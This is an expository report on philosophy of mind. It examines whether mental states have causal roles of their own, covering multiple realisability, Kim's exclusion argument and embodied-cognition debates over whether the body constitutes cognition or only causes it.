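# Do mental states have causal roles of their own, and does the body constitute cognition or only cause it?

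## What it means for a mental state to have its own causal role

Most philosophers of mind accept that mental states, such as pains, perceptions and beliefs, never occur without some physical process. They disagree about whether a mental state causes anything that its physical parts do not already cause. They also disagree about whether those parts are all in the brain or some are in the rest of the body and its surroundings.

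Both disagreements arise in an ordinary case. A person presses a kitchen sponge and feels that it is soft. Her fingers close, the sponge gives way, receptors in her skin and muscles send signals up her arm, and her brain processes them. She then decides to use the sponge on the wine glasses and not on the burnt pan. One disagreement is over which of these events only cause the feeling of softness and which are part of it. The other is over whether the feeling itself helps cause her to reach for the glasses, or whether the nerve signals and muscle commands are the whole cause.

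The sponge example comes from the sensorimotor theory of perception, on which perceiving is a skill. In *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) held that to feel softness is to exercise a practical grasp of how the input from the sponge would change if one moved one's fingers. They denied that softness detectors in the fingertips pass the quality on to the brain, or that any neural process has the quality in itself. They argued that one can always imagine a given neural process going with a feeling of hardness, but nobody can imagine squeezing something that yields in all the ways a soft thing does while feeling it as hard. The strength of this argument depends on how well imagination tracks what a feeling consists of. In *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*, O'Regan said that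 the brain's role is to enable a person to engage with the sponge. He added that she feels the softness consciously only if she attends to it, which someone chatting to a friend while washing up does not do.

### Kinds, roles and realisers

A person can press a sponge in many ways, each with its own combination of muscles, finger positions and neural signals, as O'Regan pointed out, yet she classes them all as "soft". When she decides about the glasses, she relies on the sponge being soft. The signals could have been quite different and she would have made the same decision.

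A higher-level kind is a type that groups things by what they do, whatever they are made of. Money is a higher-level kind because people can pay with coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's ledger, though these share no material. Mousetraps are another example. In *Realization*, Wilson and Craver (2006) list neck-snappers, balance cages and pit traps, which have little in common except that they catch or kill mice. Pain and the feeling of softness may also be higher-level kinds.

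A state's causal role consists of what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Smoke sets off a fire alarm, and the alarm gets people out of the building. A ringing alarm has this role whether the noise comes from a bell or a loudspeaker. Similarly, pressing something that yields typically causes a feeling of softness, which typically leads a person to call the thing soft and use it accordingly. Functionalism is the theory that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. The claim that a mental state has a causal role *of its own* is stronger. It means that the state has effects because it is, for instance, a feeling of softness, and that its causing them is not just the underlying signals causing them, described in other words.

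Realisation is the relation between a higher-level state and the lower-level state, called its realiser, that makes it the case on a particular occasion. Wilson and Craver compare it to the relation between a manager's post and the person who holds it, since the firm can replace the person without abolishing the post. The philosopher Hilary Putnam brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1960, when he likened the relation between mind and brain to that between a Turing machine, an abstract specification of a computing device, and the hardware that carries it out. Realisation is weaker than identity and holds in only one direction. A particular arrangement of spring and bar realises a mousetrap, but not the reverse. If different kinds of lower-level state can realise one mental kind, that kind is multiply realisable. Philosophers have based the case for distinct mental kinds on multiple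 realisability since 1967.

Supervenience is a looser idea. One state supervenes on others, called its supervenience base, if it cannot differ without some difference in them. *Two Views of Realization* (Wilson 2001) quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim on minerals, many of whose properties supervene on their microstructure. Two samples cannot differ in hardness, for example, unless their atoms are arranged differently, though samples with different structures may be equally hard. If feelings supervene on bodily processes, every difference in feeling comes with some bodily difference, but that alone does not settle which of those processes realise the feeling and which only accompany it.

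There is another level of description between the feeling and the nerve cells. The informational constituents of a mental state are its parts, described by the information they carry and the operations the system performs on that information. For the sponge, these might be signals about pressure on the skin, a neural code for how far the fingers have closed, and the motor commands that close them. A thermostat also has informational constituents: a temperature reading, a set value, a comparison between them and a signal to the boiler. A strip of metal can take the reading in one thermostat and a chip in another. So someone who asks whether the feeling of softness does anything that its parts do not may be comparing the feeling with cells and muscles, or with the information in them. A convincing answer to one question may not answer the other.

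Wilson, following the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, distinguishes a state's core realiser from its total realiser, using blood pressure as an example. Suppose a patient has a pressure of 120/80, and the facts that matter most to it are her strong heart and clogged arteries. These are the core realiser. They do not guarantee 120/80 by themselves, because the pressure also depends on the rest of the circulatory system. The total realiser is a state of the whole system that includes the core and is enough to guarantee the pressure. It does not include the patient's brown hair or the oxygen in the air. Her circulation would not work without oxygen, but oxygen is a background condition because it is not a state of the circulatory system. In the case of pain, the textbook core realiser is activity in C-fibres, a class of nerve fibre, and the total realiser includes whatever else must be going on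 in the nervous system for that activity to play the role of pain.

In a brain imaging study, Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues showed a picture of a face to one of each person's eyes and a picture of a house to the other. People in this situation see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although the pictures stay the same. Activity in the fusiform face area, a region at the bottom of the temporal lobe, shifted with the experience. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), the philosopher Ned Block took this region as a candidate for the core neural basis of seeing a face, meaning the part of the total neural basis that distinguishes that experience from others. He remarked that nobody thinks a fusiform face area kept alive in a bottle would have the experience.

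Block and Wilson use "core" slightly differently. Wilson's core realiser is the part that people most readily pick out as causally crucial, and he concedes that their choice depends on what they know and what they are asking. Block's is the part that makes the difference between one experience and another, regardless of who is asking. From here on, this report uses "core" in Block's sense.

### Parts and causes

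Constitution is the relation of parts or realisers to what they make up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* illustrates how this differs from causation with the example of a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of it. Showing that something is a cause therefore does not by itself rule out that it is also a part. If pressing with the fingers helps to bring about what the person goes on to feel and do, it may still be part of the feeling, or it may be only a cause, like the oven.

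Digestion is a closer comparison because, like feeling, it is a process. Swallowing a sandwich comes before digesting it and sets off the digestion. The churning of the stomach and the release of enzymes happen where and while digestion happens, because digestion consists of them. Digestion and these activities also depend on each other. A drug that blocks the enzymes slows digestion, and a doctor who halts digestion by emptying the stomach also quiets the churning. The dependence between swallowing and digestion runs only one way, since there is no digestion without swallowing, but nothing done to the digestion afterwards can undo the swallowing.

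Parts overlap their whole in space and time, while causes precede their effects. Part and whole also depend on each other, whereas an effect depends on its cause but not the reverse. These criteria easily separate the stomach from the sandwich, but blood flow in the brain is harder to classify. Block considers it a mere causal condition of consciousness, much as bananas need light and air to exist but contain no light. He thinks activity in the upper brainstem is a much better candidate for a constituent. Yet blood flow continues throughout an experience, in the same tissue, and responds to the neurons it supplies. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli 2012) stresses how tightly the brain's local blood supply follows neural activity, a coupling that brain scanners exploit. By the criteria above, then, blood flow looks like a part. One can still class it as a background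 condition, as Wilson does with oxygen, but that classification depends on where one draws the edge of the system, which is also what is in dispute when someone asks whether the fingers are part of the feeling.

### Embodied, embedded, extended, enactive

Theories of the mind that go beyond the brain are called "4E", after the initials of four views. On the embodied view, features of the body outside the brain, such as its anatomy, posture and movements, help make up some mental processes. On the embedded view, mental processes depend causally on surroundings that reduce the mental work needed. For example, children find it easier to work out a quarter of eight when they can move pieces of a pie than when they can only look at them. On the extended view, some things in the surroundings are themselves parts of a mental process. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who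 uses a notebook the way other people use memory. On the enactive view, mental processes consist at least partly in what an organism does or can do, so the skill of pressing and probing is part of the feeling of softness.

These lines follow the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which also describes a weak form of the embodied view. Evidence for the weak form includes the finding that hearing the verb "kick" activates the brain area that controls the foot. Weak embodiment is a claim about what constitutes understanding, but the constituents it proposes are all in the brain.

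A constitutive claim here is the claim that some bodily or environmental process is part of a mental process and not merely a cause of it. Strong embodied views, extended views and enactive views all make such claims, but embedded views do not. A psychologist may hardly notice the difference between embedded and extended views, since their defenders can agree on every fact about how Otto uses his notebook and still disagree about whether it is part of his remembering. Authors also sometimes use the labels loosely. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) counts cognition as embodied if the body beyond the brain plays "a significant causal or physically constitutive role", which includes views that make only a causal claim.

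### Where the two questions meet

What the feeling of softness does and what it consists of are different questions, but the answer to one bears on the other. If the feeling is a higher-level kind with several possible realisers, then calling a state a feeling of softness leaves open what makes it up on a given occasion, just as calling something a mousetrap leaves open whether it has a spring. Finger movements might be part of the feeling when someone presses a sponge but not when someone dreams of pressing one.

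It matters how strictly one takes "constitute". The Open Encyclopedia describes a classical notion on which a feature constitutes a phenomenon only if the phenomenon could not occur without it in any possible world. A spring fails that test for mousetraps, since a pit trap has none, yet it is plainly part of a trap that has one. Someone who holds that bodily skill constitutes perception may mean that perceiving is impossible without it, or only that it is one of the parts of perceiving in creatures like us. Evidence for the second claim need not support the first. Block, whom Thompson and Cosmelli quote, asks what is "a metaphysically necessary part of a metaphysically sufficient condition" of an experience. On one reading, the part must be indispensable to some set of conditions sufficient for the experience, but other sufficient sets may lack it. However, Block goes on to speak of *the*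 minimal sufficient condition, as if there were just one.

Identity theorists hold that a mental state is a brain state and has whatever effects the brain state has. Functionalists disagree with them about what the state is. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, says that functionalists identify consciousness with a role, while rival physicalists identify it with whatever implements the role. Non-reductive physicalists accept that physical states realise all mental states, but maintain that mental kinds are not physical kinds and have causal powers of their own. Kim answered that a mental state distinct from its physical realiser would have nothing left to cause.

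Block defends what he regards as the orthodox view, that nothing outside the brain is part of the minimal basis of an experience. If the right brain state occurred, however it was caused, so would the experience. He and Kenneth Aizawa press the causal-constitutive objection, that the evidence for a constitutive claim shows only causal influence. Noë holds that perceiving consists partly in the exercise of bodily skills. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that the minimal biological basis of consciousness includes processes beyond the skull. Anthony Chemero and Shaun Gallagher, among others, reject the objection's sharp contrast between causing and constituting. They understand constitution itself in terms of causal influence that runs back and forth between brain, body and surroundings.

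Functionalists usually define a mental kind by its inputs, outputs and relations to other mental states, and leave its realisers out of the definition. Endicott (2007), in *Nomic-Role Nonreductionism*, would include facts about realisation, partly because of the work on embodied cognition. This proposal bears on both questions, because knowing the kind would then involve knowing something about what can constitute it.

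## Multiple realisability as an argument for distinct mental kinds, from 1967

The identity theory, which philosophers first proposed in the late 1950s, holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam argued against it in 1967 by pointing out that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and octopuses all plausibly feel pain. If pain is one physical kind, all these animals must share some physical state that occurs whenever one of them is in pain and at no other time. Their nervous systems differ so much that Putnam thought this very unlikely. Identity theorists also held that the identities were matters of natural law, so the shared state would have to occur in anything that could possibly feel pain, including a silicon robot or a Martian with green slime in its skull.

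The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument two premises and a conclusion:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realise each mental kind.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realise a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any specific physical kind.
3. So no mental kind is identical to any specific physical kind.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 is stronger than Putnam needed, because his opponents had made a claim about every mental kind and one counterexample would refute it. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis found a gap in premise 2, though it looks like plain logic. The statements "there is only one winning lottery number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem inconsistent until one adds "per week" to the first, "this week" to the second and "last week" to the third. In the same way, pain could be C-fibre activity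 in humans and something else in molluscs. Physicists already accept identities limited in this way. The temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but this is not true of a plasma, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature.

### Fodor and the special sciences

In 1974 the philosopher Jerry Fodor extended Putnam's argument to all the "special sciences", such as psychology and economics. He relied on the difference between types and tokens. If two people both believe that it will rain, there are two tokens of one type of belief. Fodor accepted that every token mental event is a physical event, but denied that mental types correspond to physical types.

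He also took over the philosopher Ernest Nagel's account of reduction. On this account, scientists reduce one theory to another when they derive its laws from the laws of the other theory, using "bridge laws" that connect the terms of the two. Fodor's argument then runs as follows:

1. A special science reduces to physics only if bridge laws connect each of its kinds to a physical kind.
2. Many different physical kinds realise a typical special-science kind, so the only physical description that fits it in every case is a disjunction, meaning a list joined by "or" (state A, or state B, or state C, and so on).
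3. Such a disjunction is almost certainly not a kind in any physical science, and no physical law mentions it.
4. So the special sciences almost certainly do not reduce to physics, although every event they describe is a physical event.

The argument depends heavily on premise 3. For Fodor, a kind is a grouping that figures in laws, and a list of unrelated physical states does not. But if the list includes every state that could realise pain under the laws of nature, then something is in pain if and only if it is in one of those states. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, complained that Fodor had never explained why this match is not good enough for a reduction. He also rejected the answer that the list might be infinite, since nobody knows that it is, and Fodor had given no reason why an infinite list should prevent a reduction.

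Fodor's position was attractive because describing only the physical realisers seemed to miss real regularities. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a pedestrian who sees a car accident, rushes to a phone booth and dials a 9 and then a 1. Anyone who knows what she saw, what she knows and what she intends can predict that she will dial another 1. The neural events and muscle contractions that lead different people to dial it may have little in common, so a purely physiological description would not reveal the pattern.

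Putnam made a similar point in 1975 with a rigid round peg one inch across, which will not go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal. Rigidity and geometry explain this for pegs of wood, metal or glass, while a description of a peg's particles explains it only for that peg. Block added that the particles also explain things that geometry cannot, such as why the peg is rigid and when it would crumble. The higher-level explanation therefore applies to more pegs but explains less about each one.

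### Kim on jade

Jaegwon Kim supplied the missing defence of premise 3 in 1992 and then used it against Fodor. He proposed that kinds are projectible, meaning that findings about some members give reason to expect the same of others. Suppose records show that ibuprofen helped all 50,000 people with arthritis who took it. Each of them also fits the description "has arthritis or lupus". If that description picked out a kind, the records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, and therefore that it helps people with lupus. But the records contain nothing about lupus. So the disjunction is not projectible, and Fodor was right that it is not a kind.

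Jade is a disjunction of this sort, because jewellers use the name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A set of green jade samples might all be jadeite, and would then be little evidence that the next piece of nephrite will be green. "Jade is green" is therefore not a law, and jade is not a kind. Kim argued that pain is in the same position. If pain and the disjunction of its realisers occur together in every possible case, either both are kinds or neither is. If both are, premise 3 is false and pain reduces to the disjunction. If neither is, which is the view Kim preferred, there are no laws about pain as such.

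Kim's deeper argument relied on what he called the Causal Inheritance Principle, according to which a mental state on a given occasion has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it then. He also held that scientists sort things into kinds by their causal powers. So if the realisers of pain in humans and octopuses have different causal powers, human and octopus pains belong to different kinds. There could still be "local" reductions, of the form "if a creature has structure S, it is in pain if and only if it is in physical state P". Human pain might then be a genuine kind with genuine effects. Pain in general would be a concept that covers several kinds of state, just as "sleep-inducing" covers chemically unrelated drugs.

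The step from different causal powers to different kinds is open to doubt. Two things can differ in some causal powers and share others, and scientists often classify by the shared ones. Astronomers, for example, group orbiting bodies by mass, position and motion, and ignore what they are made of. Kim needs the stronger claim that members of a kind must share all their causal powers. His local reductions also face what Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, calls the generality objection. If human pain is one physical state and dog pain another, something must make them both pains. Kim answered that they both fall under the concept of pain. Pober, himself a reductionist, replies that this only raises the question of why they do.

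### Block's answer and what it concedes

Block replied that the realisers of a mental kind are unlikely to be as different from one another as arthritis and lupus. He argued that the laws of nature limit what can think and talk, and called this the Disney Principle because teacups do both in Disney films. He guessed, for example, that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think. Within those limits, natural selection and learning also push different creatures towards similar solutions to the same problem. For instance, eyes that evolved separately all need some material that lets light through without destroying the information in it.

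How far one can project from one creature to another then depends on the property. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that when an animal has learnt something about one stimulus, the probability that it will treat another the same way falls exponentially with the distance between them in an abstract psychological space. The pattern holds for pigeons seeing colours and people hearing Morse code, and Shepard showed that a good engineer would build it into any creature with certain simple needs. Block would expect it in other evolved perceivers too, however their brains worked.

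He contrasted this with an odd discovery by US Air Force dentists. Pilots in unpressurised planes in the Second World War felt pains as their sinuses expanded at altitude, and the dentists traced these pains to earlier dental work done without local anaesthetic. If this is a by-product of how human bodies realise pain, there is little reason to expect it in a creature that realises pain differently.

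Block concluded that kinds are "relative and graded". Perception, for example, is a good kind for predicting how creatures generalise but a poor one for predicting what happens when a nerve is damaged. This view saves much of Fodor's position but concedes a good deal to Kim. Block agreed that features that depend on a particular realiser do not carry over to other creatures, and he saw no reason to believe in a science of all possible perceivers. He also concluded that if "reduction" requires kinds to be all or nothing, there is no fact of the matter about whether psychology reduces to physics. He admitted that nobody knows how strong the natural limits on realisers are.

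He defends mental kinds by arguing that their realisers resemble one another, but the more alike they are, the less reason there is to call them different realisers.

### When are two realisers really different?

Philosophers had mostly assumed that mental kinds have different realisers. Some of them later used multiple realisability to defend constitutive claims about the body, so it matters whether the assumption is true. In 2000 the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argued that it does not make sense, using the example of corkscrews. A waiter's corkscrew works with a single lever, and a winged one has two arms with a rack and pinions. If two corkscrews differ in the properties that enable them to pull corks, Shapiro argued, they are different kinds of thing, and there is no single kind for them to realise. If they differ only in, say, colour, they do the job in the same way and count as one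 realisation. Either way, there is no case of one kind with several realisations.

Like Kim's argument, this one assumes that things with different causal powers cannot also belong to a common kind. By 2016 Shapiro had softened his position. In *The Multiple Realization Book*, he and Thomas Polger accepted that the two designs of corkscrew are different realisations of one kind, and set out what it takes for two things to qualify. Bermúdez and Cahen (2020), in *Fodor on multiple realizability and nonreductive physicalism*, report four conditions, which come to this:

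1. Some scheme of classification puts the two things in the same kind (the realised kind).
2. Another scheme puts them in different kinds (the realising kinds).
3. The features that make them different in the second scheme are among those that make them alike in the first.
4. The difference between them does not merely correspond to a variation within the shared kind.

A red corkscrew and a blue one fail condition 3, since colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Two waiter's corkscrews with levers of different lengths meet condition 3 but fail condition 4, because the difference in length only makes one easier to use. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one meet all four conditions, because they need different mechanical explanations of how they pull the cork.

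Polger and Shapiro doubted that mental kinds often pass this test, and Putnam's own example of the octopus shows why. Octopuses and humans both have nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to harmful stimuli. In both species some of these respond to mechanical damage, but octopuses lack the ones that respond to temperature, and they do not react to cold as humans do. So their pains differ where the mechanisms differ and are otherwise alike. Bermúdez and Cahen generalise the point. If one describes seeing broadly enough for humans and octopuses to share it, the physical differences between them explain only variations within the shared kind, and if one describes it more finely, they no longer share it.

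This reasoning could also be used to show that corkscrews are not multiply realisable, though Polger and Shapiro hold that they are. Two mechanisms rarely do a job in exactly the same way, and a winged corkscrew no doubt handles differently from a waiter's. Their comparison of human and octopus eyes also seems to support them less than they suggest. Octopuses are colour-blind because their eyes have a single pigment, and that is a difference in function. But a human eye focuses by changing the shape of its lens, and an octopus eye by moving the lens back and forth. Here, two mechanisms seem to do one job in different ways, as the two corkscrews do.

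### Rewired ferrets and horseshoe crabs

In the best-known experiment in this dispute, Sharma and colleagues (2000) rerouted the nerve fibres from the eyes of young ferrets, so that the region that would have become auditory cortex received visual signals. The animals came to see with this region, though less well than normal ferrets. Its cells responded to lines at particular angles about as selectively as cells in normal visual cortex do. But the cells formed a less orderly map, and the long-range connections between them were less regular.

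Endicott argued in 1993 that the brain's plasticity, its capacity to use different structures for the same function, counts against identifying mental kinds with physical ones. Polger denied that the ferrets support this. Weiskopf reports in *The functional unity of special science kinds* that Polger thought the rewired region behaves just like normal visual cortex, so there is only one kind of realiser in two places. The remaining differences do not help Endicott much. If the untidier map is why the ferrets see less well, it accounts for a difference in function and fails condition 4. The ferrets show that cortex can take on a new function by becoming more like the tissue that normally performs it.

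Weiskopf defends multiple realisability with a case that meets the conditions better. The visual systems of horseshoe crabs, cats and primates all produce Mach bands, which are illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a brightness gradient. The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which a strongly lit receptor dampens its neighbours' signals and so sharpens edges.

The crab and the mammal do this with very different mechanisms. Each of the crab's lateral eyes is a compound eye of about 1,000 units, whose branches inhibit one another through a network of almost randomly wired fibres, using the chemical histamine. In mammals, retinal cells lie in neat layers. Inhibition there seems to begin in horizontal cells, which have highly specific connections, use GABA and are also joined to one another electrically. Engineers have built silicon chips that perform lateral inhibition without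 chemical messengers. A drug that blocks neurotransmitter release would disrupt either animal's retina but not the chip. So the realisers differ in many ways that are irrelevant to how well they sharpen edges, as condition 4 requires.

Weiskopf acknowledges that lateral inhibition may not explain Mach bands, but points out that the inhibition itself would still have several realisers. Shapiro had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same case, that there are very few ways to build a visual system. Weiskopf agrees that evolution works under constraints, but argues that these constraints mostly concern function and leave the choice of mechanism open.

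He has a further example in which the number of possible mechanisms is enormous. A circuit of nerve cells in the lobster's gut produces a rhythm that controls digestion. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a three-neuron version of it many times with different connections, and 452,516 of the simulated circuits matched the rhythms of real lobsters closely. (Weiskopf gives the total number of simulations as two million, but the percentages he reports imply about twenty million.)

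Both cases are good evidence that biological functions can have several realisers, but weaker evidence that mental states can. Lateral inhibition is a step in seeing that a person is not aware of, and a lobster's digestion is not a mental process. Someone could accept all of Weiskopf's claims about the retina and still doubt that humans and octopuses share a state of pain.

The lobster result suggests that different realisers might be easier to find within a single species, or even a single brain, where different patterns of firing may underlie the same thought on different occasions. Bermúdez and Cahen reject this possibility. They think better candidates for realisers are properties of whole populations of neurons, such as their average firing rate, which many different firing patterns can share. If so, much of the variety disappears when the brain is described at that scale.

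### Does consciousness need a biological realiser?

Block set consciousness aside in his reply to Kim, and remarked that thought was a much better candidate than pain for multiple realisation. He returned to the question of consciousness in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, published online in 2025 and in print in 2026. Putnam's silicon robot was hypothetical in 1967, but whether a computer could be conscious is now a practical question, and most relevant theories assume that what a system is made of does not matter.

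Block distinguishes a computational role, which is a pattern of inputs, outputs and internal relations, from the subcomputational mechanism that realises it. Glass and cast iron are both fragile, for example, but glass breaks because its structure is amorphous and cast iron because it contains tiny cracks. Computational functionalists hold that anything with the right computational role is conscious. Block argues that they have not justified this assumption, and that the realiser may matter too. These realisers lie a level below a mental state's informational constituents. His main candidate is the electrochemical signalling of nervous systems, in which electrical pulses alternate with the release of chemicals between cells.

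Block's evidence comes from evolution. Comb jellies belong to what may be the oldest surviving branch of the animals, and their nervous systems are almost entirely electrical. Every animal that biologists regard as a plausible candidate for consciousness, from insects to mammals, has an electrochemical one. This is suggestive at most, because chemical synapses may just allow better learning and more flexible inhibition, which would be computational advantages. Block recognises this possibility. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him in January 2026, describes him as open to the idea that different chemicals playing the same sort of physiological role would also support consciousness.

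An obvious reply is that biological realisers have functional roles too. A chemical synapse takes in a pulse, releases a transmitter and alters the chance that the next cell will fire. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post on Block's paper, argues that any realiser fills some lower-level causal role, so the real disagreement is over which level of organisation is crucial. The post reports Block's answer that the lower levels eventually include something that is not computational, unless the universe consists of information at bottom. Even if so, this does not show that consciousness depends on anything that far down. A process can also have a causal role without being computational, as fragility shows. A functionalist could agree with Block that computation is not enough and still hold that the right causal role is enough, provided that the role includes what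 the chemistry does.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reads Block as exploring two versions of his hypothesis together. On one version, biology makes possible abilities that ordinary computers will never match in practice. On the other, a computer could seem conscious from the outside but lack the fine-grained processes that consciousness requires. In an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), a keynote speaker goes further and argues that roles and realisers are inextricably related in living, conscious beings. If that is right, Putnam's first premise fails for consciousness, because one cannot keep the role and change what fills it. Block's hypothesis is less of a threat to Putnam's argument. It would exclude the silicon robot, but humans and octopuses could still realise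 the same kind of experience in different ways, as long as both did it electrochemically.

### From distinct kinds to distinct causes

If the argument from multiple realisability succeeds, pain is not the same kind as C-fibre activity or any other single physical kind. That would not show that pain does anything its realisers do not do. Fodor himself held that each particular pain is a physical event, so a physical event causes whatever that pain causes. Psychologists might need the kind *pain* to state their laws even if an event's being a pain contributed nothing to its effects.

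Block raised this doubt at the end of his reply to Kim. People design pens to be roughly cylindrical, to have a point at one end and not to dissolve in ink, so anyone who has examined a few pens can predict a good deal about the next. But he questioned whether being a pen causes anything, since design has merely brought those properties together. He also found it hard to see how causal efficacy could come in degrees, as projectibility does. Anyone who thinks pain has causal powers of its own therefore needs a further argument, and Kim's exclusion argument is meant to show that no such argument can succeed.

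## The exclusion argument against mental causes, from 1989

A woman shuts her finger in a drawer, feels pain and winces. Jaegwon Kim argued that if the pain is distinct from its physical realiser, it does not cause the wince. He published the central idea in 1989 and an explicit version of the argument in 1992. He restated the argument and defended it at length in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005).

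The argument concerns which features of a cause matter to its effect. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the pitch and loudness matter, but the meaning of the word she sings does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* uses this example from the philosopher Fred Dretske to explain the worry about mental states. An event in a woman's nervous system makes her wince, and that event may also be a pain. But the fact that it is a pain might be as irrelevant to the wince as the word's meaning is to the shattering.

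### The argument step by step

Applied to the drawer, Kim's argument needs five premises:

1. Supervenience: the pain depends on the state of the woman's nervous system at that moment, and anyone in the same state would be in pain. Call this state N.
2. Distinctness: pain is not the same property as N, since other creatures can be in pain without being in N.
3. Closure: whenever something causes a physical event, the event also has a physical cause at the same time.
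4. Exclusion: if one thing is enough to cause an event, nothing distinct from it that happens at the same time also causes the event, except in cases of overdetermination. An example of overdetermination is a man whom two marksmen shoot at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him.
5. No systematic overdetermination: winces do not regularly have two causes in the way that the man's death does.

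N has to be the pain's total realiser, because C-fibre activity alone would not guarantee pain.

The wince is a physical event, a contraction of muscles in the woman's face. So by closure, if the pain causes it, it also has a physical cause at the same time as the pain. That cause is most plausibly N, because N is sufficient for the pain and the pain, on this supposition, is sufficient for the wince. If the pain and N are distinct, the wince has two sufficient causes. But it is not overdetermined, so one of the two is not a cause. If we rejected N, closure would require another physical cause, and the same choice would arise again. So the pain is not a cause of the wince unless it is identical with N.

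Kim extended the argument to the pain's supposed mental effects, such as the wish to hold the finger under cold water. He held that one can produce a supervening state only by producing its base. Aspirin, for example, relieves a headache by acting on the body, and nobody can put a thought into another person's mind without affecting that person's brain. So the pain could cause the wish only by causing the wish's neural base, and the argument about the wince applies to that physical event too. Kim compared the regular succession of mental states to the successive shadows of a moving car.

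Closure is a weaker premise than it may look. It allows for immaterial souls that never affect anything physical. It even allows a physical event to have a non-physical cause in addition to its physical one, and only exclusion rules that out.

### Which premise to reject

Kim thought that every physicalist should accept supervenience and closure, and he did not see how anyone could successfully challenge exclusion, which left distinctness as the premise to reject. He proposed to define a mental state by its causal role and then look for the state that fills that role in a given species. If pain is whatever is caused by tissue damage and causes winces, and N fills that role in this woman, then her pain is her being in N and has all of N's effects. Kim believed that this could be done for thoughts and intentions but not for the way pain feels, because two people's states might have the same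 causes and effects and yet feel different. His solution therefore leaves the felt quality of pain with no effects.

Dualists who think the mind acts on the body reject closure. Epiphenomenalists accept the whole argument and conclude that pains cause nothing. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede less, holding that N produces the wince and that the pain is relevant only to explaining it.

Other philosophers deny that the pain and N have the same effect. On their view, N causes this particular muscle contraction, while the pain is responsible for the contraction being a wince. Many slightly different contractions could also have been winces. But N guarantees the contraction, and the contraction guarantees a wince, so the wince still has two sufficient causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

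Fodor holds that each particular pain is a physical event, though pain is not a physical kind, and this view raises a different problem for Kim. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri show in *The "Supervenience Argument"* that Kim's stated premises do not refute it, because the exclusion premise is about events and the distinctness premise is about properties. If the woman's pain and her being in N are one event, there is only one cause, and the premises prove only that any pain with effects is a physical event, which Fodor already accepts.

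To get further, Kim needs his theory of events, on which an event is a thing's having a property at a time and different properties make different events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object that this assumption by itself contradicts Fodor. They add that it fits badly with exclusion. For example, killing and murdering are different properties, so on Kim's theory Brutus's killing Caesar and his murdering Caesar are two events. They share many effects, but they are not independent causes like the marksmen's shots.

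Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Qualia and Mental Causation in a Physical World* avoids the problem by stating the argument entirely in terms of properties. This version assumes that every physical event that has a cause has one whose physical properties are enough for it, and that if one property is enough, no distinct property also contributes. It applies to Fodor, but it relies heavily on the second assumption, exclusion, and the case for exclusion depends on what "distinct" means.

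In a 1989 passage quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, Kim wrote that a full cause of an event "appears to exclude other independent purported causes". By 2005 his principle excluded any distinct cause, independent or not. A pain may be distinct from its base N, but it is not independent of N, because N guarantees it. Their occurring together is therefore not the extraordinary coincidence that two independent causes of every wince would be. Kim agreed that the pain and N are not separate causal chains, and inferred that the exception for overdetermination does not apply to them. One could equally infer that the exclusion principle was never plausible for such cases.

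The blog post *Mental/mental causal exclusion cases* describes someone who pushes at a door and sees that a chair is blocking it. She then believes both that a chair is blocking the door and that something is. If she stops pushing, it would be odd to insist that only one of these beliefs can have made her stop.

Kim had a further argument against treating both the pain and N as sufficient causes of the wince. On that view, if N had been absent and everything else had stayed as similar as possible, the pain would still have caused the wince, which would then have had no physical cause, contrary to closure. Block replied that if Cain and Abel had eaten different helpings of the same foods for ten years, their bodies would have been made of different molecules, but Cain would still have strangled Abel. Similarly, if the woman had not been in N, she would probably have been in a slightly different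 neural state, felt the pain and winced, so the wince would still have had a physical cause.

### Do causal powers drain away?

Block's main objection, in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003), is that the argument would exclude far more than mental causes. N itself supervenes on something, since there is no mental difference without a neural one, no neural difference without a biochemical one, and no biochemical difference without an atomic one. If N excludes the pain, N's biochemical base should exclude N, and the atomic base should exclude the biochemical one. Only the properties of elementary particles would then have effects, so a virus would never cause a fever by being a virus.

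There may also be no elementary particles. The physicist Hans Dehmelt suggested that matter might go on dividing without end, and Block considered this an open question in physics. If every level has another below it, then by the exclusion argument each level loses its causal power to the one below, and nothing ever causes anything.

Block imagined a tobacco company's lawyer using this argument in court. The lawyer argues that nobody knows whether matter has a bottom level, so nobody knows whether cancer ever causes death, and the company owes no damages. This conclusion is absurd, because we know that some things cause others even though the structure of matter is an open question. So the exclusion argument must contain a mistake, which Block thought was the exclusion premise. He conceded that one might dispute the step from "every level loses its causal power to the next" to "there is no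 causation". But this only adds an open question in logic to the one in physics, and depending on both would not make the lawyer's case any better.

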